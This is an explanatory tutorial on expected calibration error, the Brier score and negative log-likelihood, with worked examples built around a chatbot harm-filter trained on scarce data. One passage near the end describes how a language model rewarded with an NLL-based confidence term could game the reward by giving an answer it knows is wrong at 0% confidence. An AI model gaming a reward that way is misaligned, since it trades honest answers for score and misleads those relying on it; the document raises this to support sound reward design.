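# Expected calibration error, the Brier score and negative log-likelihood as measures of a classifier's uncertainty when data are scarce

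## What does it mean for a classifier's probabilities to be right?

A probabilistic classifier gives each possible class a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. A medical classifier might give a scan a 15% probability of showing a tumour, and a doctor must then decide how far to rely on that figure. Researchers commonly judge such probabilities with three measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions with similar probabilities and averages the gap between each group's predicted probability and its observed frequency. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends only on the probability the classifier gave the true class, and it penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Lower is better for all three. All three are harder to interpret when data are scarce, whether because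 the classifier had few examples to learn from or because its evaluators have few examples to test it on.

### A filter in two versions

Suppose a classifier screens requests to a chatbot by outputting the probability that each request is harmful. Its developers train two versions of the same design, one on 500 requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and the other on 50,000.

Both sizes are realistic. Developers call such filters guard models, and in *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one on 40,000 labelled examples and judged its probabilities by ECE, the Brier score and NLL. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that safety classifiers are usually trained on thousands of hand-picked examples, which take time and money to gather, and that some developers have too few to train a good classifier for each risk on their platform.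 Still, according to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its own model that reasons directly from a written policy.

Many guard models are language models, which produce words rather than class probabilities. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) obtains probabilities by taking the model's internal scores for the label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and rescaling them to sum to one.

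A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it ranks first. If the filter gives a request a 10% probability of being harmful, it classes the request as harmless with 90% confidence. With two classes, confidence cannot fall below 50%. Accuracy is the share of requests that the classifier puts in the right class, regardless of confidence, so a correct answer at 51% counts as much as one at 99%.

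The difference between 51% and 99% matters when someone acts on it. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that decides alone when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the request to a human or a stronger model. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a medical system that should call in a doctor whenever the chance of a wrong diagnosis exceeds 5%. If the system is underconfident, the doctor spends time on cases it would have got right, and if it is overconfident, patients get unnecessary treatment or miss treatment they need.

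A threshold also needs scores that are spread over a range of values. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a guard model that reasons before it answers were at zero or one. When the researchers allowed the model to flag only 1% of harmless content by mistake, its recall, the share of harmful content that it catches, fell to about a tenth of its previous value.

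### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. About 80% of the requests that the filter rates 80% likely to be harmful should actually be harmful, and the same should hold for every other probability. If p̂ is the predicted probability and Y = 1 denotes a harmful request, calibration means that P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p for every value p that the filter outputs.

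You can't check whether a classifier's probability is right from a single prediction. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of a case with a predicted probability of 0.7. The outcome is either 0 or 1, so the prediction is off by 0.7 or 0.3, and neither error shows that 0.7 was wrong. If the classifier assigns 0.7 to ten cases and gets seven right, its predictions are perfectly calibrated for that set.

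The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram. To draw one, you group test predictions into bins by confidence and plot each bin's average confidence against its share of correct answers. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Lane plots an example with 500 simulated cases in ten bins and adds standard-error bars to the points. The bars are longer for probabilities near 0.5 than for those near zero or one, and they generally get longer when a bin holds fewer cases.

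Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, meaning confidence higher than the share of correct answers. Points above it show underconfidence. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, considers overconfidence the worse fault because it gives users a false sense of security. He also points out that one model can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

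Guard models have tended towards overconfidence. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them across twelve datasets. On one set of user requests, three widely used models made most of their predictions with confidence between 90% and 100%. The lowest average ECE of any model was 14.4% on user requests and 11.4% on chatbot responses. On requests that attackers had disguised to get past safety training, one model had an ECE of 34.9% despite an F1 score of 92.8%. The F1 score combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that are correct. Later guard models have had lower ECEs. Lek and colleagues report an average of 8.75% for theirs, and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports 4.3% for its model that outputs only a label. These studies used different test data, so their figures can't be used to rank the models, but they suggest that severe overconfidence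 is avoidable.

The word "calibrated" is ambiguous in a way that can mislead even when there are only two classes. Most studies compare confidence with accuracy, which is a weaker test than comparing the probability of harm with the frequency of harm. Suppose the filter gives half of all requests a 90% probability of being harmful and the other half 10%, so its confidence in its predictions is always 90%. If 80% of the first half and none of the second half are harmful, the filter is right about 80% of the first half and all of the second, or 90% overall. Its confidence matches its accuracy, yet both of its probabilities of harm are ten percentage points too high. Lane calls the weaker property confidence calibration. The stronger property, class-wise calibration, requires the probability of each class to be calibrated separately, so errors in different classes cannot cancel out.

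### Telling cases apart

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose the base rate of harmful requests, meaning their share of all requests, is 10%. A forecaster who gives every request a 10% probability of being harmful is calibrated, since 10% of them are harmful. The forecaster's confidence also matches the accuracy of the forecasts, because every request is called harmless with 90% confidence and 90% of them are. But the forecasts are the same for every request, so a filter built on them would catch nothing. Bhatt and colleagues use a forecast of this kind to argue that calibration is "orthogonal to accuracy".

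A classifier can also separate the classes perfectly and still give badly wrong probabilities. For example, a filter might give every harmful request a 60% probability of being harmful and every harmless one 40%, when everything at 60% is harmful and nothing at 40% is. Recalibration, which means adjusting a trained classifier's probabilities with a function fitted on held-out data, would move the 60% to near 100% and the 40% to near zero. It can't make the forecaster who always says 10% distinguish between cases, because any adjustment of a constant is another constant. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) treats this inability as a separate kind of error, refinement error, which falls as the predictions capture more of the variation in outcomes and reaches zero when the prediction fully determines the outcome.

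A model can be better than another at ranking examples but worse calibrated. Among the guard models that Lek and colleagues compared, Qwen3Guard was the best on average at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but it was less well calibrated than their own model, with an average ECE of 13.84% against 8.75%. The three measures respond differently to such a case. Bhatt and colleagues class the Brier score and NLL as general measures that reflect both calibration and accuracy, while ECE reflects only calibration and needs to be reported with accuracy.

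A filter can also be calibrated, separate cases fairly well and still give individual requests the wrong probability. Suppose it gives an 80% probability of harm to every request in a batch that is half English and half Welsh, and that 95% of the English requests are harmful but only 65% of the Welsh ones. The average is 80%, so the filter is calibrated at that level, but its probability is wrong for both groups. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) counts this as a loss of information, distinct from miscalibration, because the filter gives the same probability to cases it could have told apart. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) concludes that calibration is a guarantee about a population and does not identify which predictions to trust.

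A probability is right in a stronger sense than calibration if it equals the actual frequency of harm among all requests with the same content and context. Users would want this, but evaluators can rarely check it, because a given request usually turns up once, with one label. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) explains that one observation is not enough to estimate a probability unless one assumes that similar cases behave alike.

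### Noise and lack of knowledge

Even a perfect filter would be unsure about some requests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use two questions to distinguish two reasons for being unsure. Will a coin land heads or tails? Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone might give each answer 50% in both cases, but more knowledge, such as a dictionary entry, would settle only the second question. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because it comes from randomness in the outcome, while uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge.

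Both occur in the chatbot filter. Suppose somebody asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the annotators split evenly on whether the request is harmful. Valdenegro-Toro classes such disagreement as aleatoric. A 50% probability is then correct, and labelling more requests would not change it. Now suppose a request uses slang absent from the 500 training examples. The 500-example filter might again output 50%, while the 50,000-example filter, trained on many requests containing that slang, outputs 97%. In this case the 50% reflected missing knowledge, which the additional training data supplied.

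The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the example makes it look. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into parts. One is the gap between the trained model and the best model of the same type, which depends strongly on the amount of training data. Another is the gap between that best model and the ideal predictor, which comes from the choice of model type and can persist however much data the developers collect. Apparent noise can also disappear when the inputs change. If a filter received the whole conversation, for example, its input might include the reason someone was asking about cleaning products. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, arguing that researchers use the two words for more mathematical quantities than a two-way split can represent. For the two filters, it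 is enough to ask how much of the error would disappear if the developers labelled more requests without changing the design or the inputs.

ECE, the Brier score and NLL, computed from one filter's results, cannot show whether a 50% prediction comes from disagreement among annotators or from unfamiliar slang, because they score only the final probability. If the filter gives 50% to one request of each kind and both turn out to be harmful, both predictions receive the same penalty.

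Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by training models to output a distribution over possible probabilities, whose spread would represent the model's lack of knowledge. Bengs and colleagues show that a common way of scoring such outputs, averaging an ordinary loss over the distribution, does not produce such a spread. In their coin example, the best-scoring distribution puts all its weight on the frequency observed so far, whether the coin has been tossed ten times or ten thousand, so the model learns to express full certainty. This happens because outcomes provide evidence about the true probability of heads, but the data contain no record of how unsure the model should be.

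We can learn somewhat more by comparing two filters. Valdenegro-Toro explains that the expected Brier score or NLL splits into the distance between the predicted and true probabilities and the distance between the true probabilities and the outcomes. Only the first part depends on the classifier, and the second is noise. If both filters are tested on the same requests with the same inputs, the noise adds the same amount to both expected scores, so the difference between them reflects how much closer one filter comes to the true probabilities than the other.

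### Scarce training data and scarce test data

Developers normally divide their labelled examples into a training set for fitting the classifier, a test set for measuring the result and, if they recalibrate, a calibration set for fitting the adjustment. A flexible classifier can fit its training labels almost perfectly, which makes its probabilities look better on those examples than they will on new ones. A recalibration function can also look better on the data used to fit it than on new data. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* therefore fits the function on an independent split or rotates the data so that no case helps to adjust its own prediction.

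A shortage of training data changes the classifier itself. The filter trained on 500 examples learned from few kinds of request, so its probabilities may be poor on the next one. Testing it on a million requests would measure that defect very precisely but would not correct it.

A shortage of test data makes calibration harder to measure reliably but does not change the classifier. Suppose the 50,000-example filter is perfectly calibrated and the test set contains ten requests to which it gives an 80% probability of being harmful. The chance that exactly eight of them are harmful is about 30%, so in roughly seven such tests out of ten, the observed frequency will differ from 80% even though the filter is perfectly calibrated. The standard deviation of that frequency is about 13 percentage points with ten requests and 1.3 points with a thousand. Lane points out more generally that most calibration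 measures should be zero for a perfectly calibrated classifier but can be above zero on a finite dataset by chance.

Training data and test data are often scarce at the same time. A team with 600 labelled requests that trains on 500 has 100 left for testing, and any calibration set must also come from those 100. Moving labels from training to testing makes the measurement more precise but probably makes the filter worse. A team with 50,000 requests to train on can usually spare several thousand more for testing. If the first team reports a higher ECE than the second, its filter may be worse, or its small test set may have inflated the figure.

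## What do the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood measure?

The Brier score and NLL both score each prediction against its outcome and average over the test cases, so neither needs the bins that ECE relies on. The same predicted probability gives the best expected score under both, but they penalize wrong probabilities by very different amounts.

### The formulas

With two classes, let p̂ᵢ be the probability that the classifier gives the positive class in case i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the case is positive and 0 if it is negative. For the chatbot filter, "positive" means harmful. Over n cases:

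Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − yᵢ)²

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln p̂ᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − p̂ᵢ)]

One of the two terms in the square brackets is always zero, so NLL is the average of −ln of the probability the filter gave the true class. If the filter gives a harmful request an 80% probability of being harmful, that request contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the Brier sum and −ln 0.8 = 0.223 to the NLL sum.

With more than two classes, p̂ᵢₖ is the probability for class k, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

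Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (p̂ᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢₖ ln p̂ᵢₖ

For two classes, the second NLL formula gives the same value as the first, but the second Brier formula gives twice the value of the first because it counts the same error once for each class. The second Brier formula ranges from 0 to 2, while the first ranges from 0 to 1.

Brier (1950) introduced the Brier score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, using a scale from 0 to 2. The ten rain forecasts in his example score 0.19, or about 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale that is now more common for two classes.

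Some papers rescale Brier's sum over the classes. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, halves it, and Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, divide it by the number of classes. With ten classes, a score of 0.50 in Brier's version becomes 0.25 when halved and 0.05 when divided by ten. A paper's formula may not match its reported scores. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, defines the score as a sum over classes, but the figures for CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, match an average. You can usually identify the version from the score of a forecast that gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, that score is 0.90 for the sum, 0.45 for half the sum and 0.09 for the average.

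NLL causes less trouble of this kind, though it is also called log loss, cross-entropy and the logarithmic score. Some authors use base-2 instead of natural logarithms, which makes every value about 1.44 times as large. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace NLL back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

### Why honest probabilities score best

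Brier worried that forecasters would focus on the scoring system instead of the weather. If forecasters can improve their score by stating something other than their real estimate, some will, and the score then stops measuring what they know. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive because its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

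Both scores are strictly proper, and a little calculus is enough to show it. Suppose a request has a probability q of being harmful and the filter states p̂. The squared error is (1 − p̂)² with probability q and p̂² otherwise, so

expected Brier score = q(1 − p̂)² + (1 − q)p̂²

The derivative with respect to p̂ is 2(p̂ − q). It is negative while p̂ is below q and positive once p̂ is above q, so the expected score reaches its only minimum at p̂ = q. For NLL,

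expected NLL = −q ln p̂ − (1 − q) ln(1 − p̂)

and the derivative is (p̂ − q) / [p̂(1 − p̂)]. The denominator is positive, so the sign changes at the same place and the minimum is again at p̂ = q. Gneiting and Raftery give the general result for any number of classes.

Some plausible scores fail this test. The mean absolute error, for example, averages |p̂ − y| without squaring. If q is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected error of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, while stating 1 gives only 0.2, so a forecaster judged this way does best by claiming certainty. Accuracy, which ignores confidence, is a milder case. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) classes the misclassification error as proper but not strictly proper. When the true probability is 80%, no forecast has a lower expected error than 80%, but 51% and 99% have the same expected error.

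The best possible expected score is usually above zero. When q is 0.8, a filter that states 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.16 and an expected NLL of 0.500. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) simulated predictions that equalled the true probabilities, which were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and found a median Brier score of 0.167. Hoessly regards an observed Brier score of exactly zero as a likely sign of overfitting or a mistake, because it requires every prediction to be 0% or 100% and correct.

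### Ten cases worked through

Suppose the filter rates five requests 90% likely to be harmful, and four of them are. It rates another five 30% likely to be harmful, and two of them are.

For the Brier score, the four harmful requests in the first group contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each and the harmless one contributes 0.9² = 0.81, for a sum of 0.85. In the second group, the two harmful requests contribute 0.49 each and the three harmless ones 0.09 each, for a sum of 1.25. Dividing the total of 2.10 by the ten requests gives a Brier score of 0.210, or 0.420 on Brier's original scale.

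The first group contributes 4 × 0.105 + 2.303 = 2.724 to the total NLL, and the second contributes 2 × 1.204 + 3 × 0.357 = 3.478. The mean over the ten predictions is 0.620.

The two scores mean little without a comparison. A forecaster who knows only the base rate, here six in ten, and says 60% every time gets a Brier score of 0.240 and an NLL of 0.673. The filter did somewhat better on both.

### Calibration plus refinement

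The filter is miscalibrated, since its 90% should have been 80% and its 30% should have been 40%. It also has refinement error, since both groups mix harmful and harmless requests. The Brier score is exactly the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term.

To see why, take a group of cases that all received the prediction p̂, and let f be the share that turned out positive. The mean squared error in the group is f(1 − p̂)² + (1 − f)p̂², which rearranges to (p̂ − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, and it stays the same whatever probability the group gets. In the example:

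- Calibration: ½ × (0.9 − 0.8)² + ½ × (0.3 − 0.4)² = 0.010
- Refinement: ½ × (0.8 × 0.2) + ½ × (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.200

They add up to 0.210. This calculation treats the ten cases as the whole population. In a real test, finding four harmful requests out of five would be weak evidence that 90% was too high.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) credits this two-part split to the meteorologist Frederick Sanders and shows how to get from it to a three-part version. The variance within groups equals the total variance of the outcomes minus the variance between groups. Refinement error is therefore the difference between two quantities, called uncertainty and resolution. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240, which is also the Brier score of the forecaster who always says 60%. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed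 frequencies lie from the base rate. Here they are 0.8 and 0.4, each 0.2 away, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.040. The full decomposition, which Allan Murphy published in 1973, is

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability = 0.240 − 0.040 + 0.010 = 0.210

"Reliability" is an awkward name for the calibration term, because a larger value means worse calibration. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that a forecast beats the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. The filter does so, because it gains 0.040 from telling requests apart and loses 0.010 by stating the wrong probabilities.

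The arithmetic is simple here because the filter uses only two values. Most classifiers give nearly every case its own probability, so the cases don't fall into groups, and researchers have to estimate the observed frequency at each prediction. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* notes that people agree on what the three parts mean but disagree on their exact form.

### The same split for NLL

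Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score splits in this way, for any finite number of classes. The result needs two definitions. The entropy e(q) is the expected score of a forecaster who states q when q is the true probability. The divergence d(p, q) is the extra expected score from stating p instead. Then

expected score = e(base rate) − average d(base rate, f) + average d(p̂, f)

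where f is the actual frequency among cases that received the prediction p̂. The three terms are again uncertainty, resolution and reliability.

For the Brier score, e(q) is q(1 − q) and d(p, q) is (p − q)², which gives back Murphy's formula. For NLL, e(q) is the Shannon entropy, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

d(p, q) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

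Applied to the ten cases, the two scores split as follows.

| Part | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | 0.040 | 0.086 |
| Refinement error (uncertainty − resolution) | 0.200 | 0.587 |
| Reliability, or calibration error (added) | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| Score | 0.210 | 0.620 |

The order of the arguments matters for NLL because the Kullback–Leibler divergence isn't symmetric. Under the usual definition, the actual frequency must come first. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) write it that way in *V-ECE*, but *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019), which gives both decompositions, puts the forecast first. If the forecast comes first in the example, the calibration term is 0.029 and the parts no longer add up to 0.620.

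Berta and colleagues also describe the calibration term as the amount by which the best possible recalibration would lower the score. In the example, the best recalibration changes predictions of 90% to 80% and predictions of 30% to 40%. The Brier score then falls from 0.210 to 0.200 and NLL from 0.620 to 0.587, and these remaining values are the refinement error.

### How the penalties differ

The table below shows what a single case costs, depending on the probability that the classifier gave the true class.

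| Probability given to the true class | Squared error | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.303 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.605 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.908 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

Once the true class has only a 10% probability, the Brier score for that prediction can get only a little worse, but its NLL rises by 2.303 every time the probability falls by another factor of ten. Suppose the filter had rated the one harmless request in its first group 99.9% likely to be harmful instead of 90%. The filter's Brier score would rise by about 0.019, to 0.229, which is still slightly better than the base-rate forecaster's. Its NLL would rise by 0.46, to 1.081, which is far worse than the base-rate forecaster's 0.673.

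The scores also penalize small errors differently. Hoessly shows that a prediction that is off by ε adds ε² to the expected Brier score, whatever the true probability q. It adds roughly ε²/[2q(1 − q)] to the expected NLL, which grows as q approaches 0 or 1. For example, predicting 2% when the true probability is 1% adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, and so does predicting 51% when it is 50%. The first error adds 0.0031 to the expected NLL, while the second adds only 0.0002. Ovadia and colleagues list a drawback of each score that comes from this difference. NLL can overemphasize probabilities in the tails, and the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of infrequent events.

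The two scores also differ in how they treat the direction of an error. If the true probability is 80%, stating either 90% or 70% raises the expected Brier score by 0.010 over stating 80%. The expected NLL rises by 0.044 for the overconfident 90% and by 0.026 for the underconfident 70%. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that, with two classes, if two forecasts miss by the same amount in opposite directions, the less confident one has the better expected logarithmic score. The choice between the scores therefore depends partly on how much harm overconfidence does. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) makes this argument and suggests the Brier score for tasks where overconfidence is less dangerous.

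### Infinite scores and clipping

NLL has no upper limit because −ln p grows without bound as p, the probability given to the true class, approaches zero. If a classifier gives the true class a probability of zero in even one case out of a million, its average NLL is infinite. MacKay thinks an infinite penalty is sometimes appropriate, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt and can't bet again. The usual advice, which statisticians call Cromwell's rule, is never to assign a probability of 0 or 1 to anything uncertain.

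Computers round very small probabilities to zero, and NLL is infinite if the true class has probability zero. Many programs therefore clip the probabilities before they compute NLL, replacing values below a small number ε with ε and values above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. The NLL of a single case is then at most −ln ε.

Clipping keeps the NLL finite but makes it depend on ε. Suppose the filter had been 100% sure that the one harmless request in the first group was harmful. With ε = 10⁻¹⁵, the loss on that request is 34.5 and the NLL for all ten is 3.84. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the loss is 16.1 and the NLL is 2.00. Clipping also removes any difference between probabilities below ε, so the score is no longer strictly proper in that range. Anyone comparing two classifiers by NLL should use the same ε for both and report it. If clipping changes the NLL noticeably, it makes more sense to clip the probabilities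 that users see as well, because otherwise the score is for a more cautious classifier than the one in use.

### When the two scores disagree

Because these penalties differ so much, the two scores can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose two filters, A and B, each classify nine of ten requests correctly. A assigns the true class a probability of 95% on each of the nine requests it gets right and 0.1% on the one it gets wrong. B assigns the true class 70% on each of its nine correct requests and 30% on the other.

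| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Brier score | 0.102 | 0.130 |
| NLL | 0.737 | 0.441 |

A has the better Brier score, but B has the better NLL because of a single request, where A gave the true class a probability of only 0.1%. If A had given it 5%, A's NLL would have been 0.346 and A would have been better on both scores. On a small test set, a ranking by NLL may therefore depend on one or two confident mistakes.

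The two scores can disagree about which model is better even in expectation, not just because of unlucky test cases. Hoessly repeats an example in which an event has a 10% probability, one model predicts 0% and another predicts 25%. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.1000 against 0.1125, because 0 is closer to 0.10 than 0.25 is. But its expected NLL is infinite, against 0.398 for the second. A larger test set would make the disagreement clearer. Most people would probably prefer the second model, which allows for the event, particularly if the event is a disaster.

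With three or more classes, the scores can also disagree because the Brier score depends on how a forecaster spreads the remaining probability over outcomes that didn't happen. In MacKay's example, two people forecast a football match that Brazil goes on to win. One gives 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss. The other gives 55%, 45% and 0%. The second gave the actual result a higher probability and has the better NLL, 0.60 against 0.69. But the first has the better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.20 in MacKay's version, which halves the usual score. MacKay finds this "rather unfair". It can't happen with two classes, because one probability fixes the other.

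Bröcker's decomposition shows that a better-informed forecast, once recalibrated, does at least as well on every strictly proper score. If the forecasts are miscalibrated, or if neither contains all the information in the other, their ranking can depend on the score, and the decomposition doesn't determine which is better.

### Which score to use

One way to choose between the Brier score and NLL is to ask what decisions people will make with the probabilities. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, assign a loss of c to a false alarm and 1 − c to a missed case. Someone who trusts the probabilities should act whenever the probability is at least c. Averaging the loss from the resulting mistakes evenly over all values of c between 0 and 1 gives the Brier score, apart from a constant factor. Weighting each c by 1/[c(1 − c)]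 instead gives NLL, so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 50%.

So NLL suits a filter whose users would act on a 1% risk, and the Brier score suits one whose users might set the threshold anywhere. Neither is ideal if the range of plausible thresholds is narrow. Critics of the Brier score in medicine object that it averages over thresholds no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues accept this objection and propose versions of both scores that average only over a chosen range, such as 5% to 20%. They call one of these a clipped Brier score, but it restricts the thresholds and doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

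Other arguments for NLL don't depend on decisions. It gives the same total whether you score a chain of events step by step or all at once. Suppose a filter gives a 50% probability that a request is harmful and a 40% probability that a harmful request concerns weapons. If both turn out true, the separate penalties are 0.693 and 0.916, which add up to the penalty for the combined probability of 20%. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) adds that the score measures information, since −log₂ p is the number of bits one learns when an event of probability p occurs. MacKay connects NLL to betting. If a gambler stakes the optimal amount each time, the gambler's money grows at a rate equal to the bookmaker's average NLL minus the gambler's.

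With more than two classes, NLL is also essentially the only strictly proper score that is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability assigned to the true class. Researchers disagree about whether locality is an advantage. Gneiting and Raftery quote the statistician José Bernardo in favour of it, but note that atmospheric scientists have argued against it because they want to give credit for near misses. That argument is stronger for temperatures than for classes with no natural order.

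The main argument for the Brier score is that it is bounded, so no single case can dominate the average and nobody needs to choose an ε. The bound also matters when training language models. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to give an answer together with its confidence q. The reward was 1 point for a correct answer, minus the squared error of q. If the answer is right with probability p and the model honestly states q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model always does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If NLL replaced the squared error, the model could receive exactly zero by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would receive an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. The deliberate wrong answer would have the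 higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. On questions that require combining several documents, a model trained with the Brier reward had an ECE of 0.03 and accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% for a model rewarded only for correct answers.

This argument applies to rewards that add two scores together, so it isn't a reason to avoid NLL when evaluating a finished classifier. For evaluation, it seems best to report both the Brier score and NLL. Computing both takes little extra computation, and if they lead to different conclusions, the cause is often a few very confident mistakes worth checking.

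### A lower score does not mean better calibration

A classifier with a lower Brier score is not necessarily better calibrated, and the same is true of NLL. Hoessly lists the belief that a lower Brier score means better calibration among the common misconceptions in clinical research.

A classifier can be worse calibrated than another and still have a lower Brier score and NLL, as the ten cases show. The forecaster who always predicts 60% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.240 and an NLL of 0.673. The filter is miscalibrated in both groups but has lower scores, 0.210 and 0.620, because distinguishing between requests lowers them by more than miscalibration raises them.

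Two forecasts can also have the same Brier score but differ in calibration. In one of Hoessly's simulations, a model overstated every probability by 0.1. In another, each prediction was off by 0.1 in a random direction. Both models had a median Brier score of 0.176, compared with 0.166 for predicting the true probabilities. The first model's predictions were 0.095 too high on average. The second model's were right on average and, except near 0 and 1, calibrated, because a prediction of 60% covers equal numbers of cases whose true probabilities are 50% and 70%. The extra 0.01 therefore came from miscalibration in the first model and nearly all from refinement error in the second. Comparing scores across datasets is even riskier. Hoessly's osteoporosis model that overstated probabilities by 0.1 scored 0.064, while predicting the true probabilities of smoking scored 0.168, largely because osteoporosis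 is rarer.

Resin recalibrated seven real image classifiers in several ways and found the same conflict. One method was histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin. On CIFAR-10, applying it to each class separately improved calibration, cutting the average calibration term of the Brier score from 0.063 to 0.009, in hundredths. But the Brier score itself rose from 0.781 to 1.832 on the same scale, and accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0%.

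However, the recalibrated probabilities no longer summed to one, and Resin found them badly miscalibrated by a stricter standard that considers all the classes together. Still, a similar conflict appeared on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, even after Resin rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. The calibration term fell slightly, from 0.039 to 0.036, while the Brier score rose from 0.327 to 0.532.

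If a team recalibrates a two-class filter with a strictly increasing function, a lower expected score means better calibration. Different predictions stay different and keep their order, so the new probabilities separate the requests as well as the old ones did. Refinement error therefore can't change, and any change in the expected score comes from calibration. Changing 90% to 80% and 30% to 40% is an adjustment of this kind, but histogram binning isn't, because it merges distinct predictions. This reasoning also doesn't apply to two filters trained on different data. If the one trained on 50,000 requests has a lower Brier score than the one trained on 500, it may be better calibrated, better at telling requests apart, or both, and its developers need a separate estimate of calibration error to find out which.

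## What does expected calibration error measure, and what does it miss?

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual way to estimate calibration separately from a classifier's ability to tell cases apart.

### From the true calibration error to the binned estimate

With two classes, let c(p) be the actual frequency of positive cases among all those that receive the prediction p. Then

true calibration error = E|c(p̂) − p̂|

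where E denotes the average over the whole population. Berta and colleagues interpret it as the average amount of probability by which the model is wrong. A value of 0.05 means that the filter's probabilities differ from the actual frequencies by five percentage points on average.

Nobody can compute this from a test set, because c(p) is unknown and a classifier may give no two requests exactly the same probability. ECE gets around this by pooling similar predictions:

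1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and put each test prediction in its bin.
2. In each bin, compute the mean prediction p̄ and the share of positive cases ȳ.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two.
4. Average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the test cases.

With n_b cases in bin b and n cases in all, this gives

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |ȳ_b − p̄_b|

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated", because only the true calibration error is an expectation (an average over the whole population). They found that ECE can be higher or lower than the true calibration error, depending on the number of bins and the size of the test set.

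In the ten-case example, the filter rated five requests 90% likely to be harmful, and four of them were. It rated the other five 30% likely to be harmful, and two of them were. With ten bins of equal width, the two groups fall into separate bins. In each bin, the mean prediction differs from the fraction of harmful requests by 0.1, so ECE is 0.1. If the same predictions go into a single bin, their mean is 0.6 and six of the ten requests are harmful, so ECE is 0. The overestimate in one group cancels the underestimate in the other because ECE averages within each bin before taking the absolute value.

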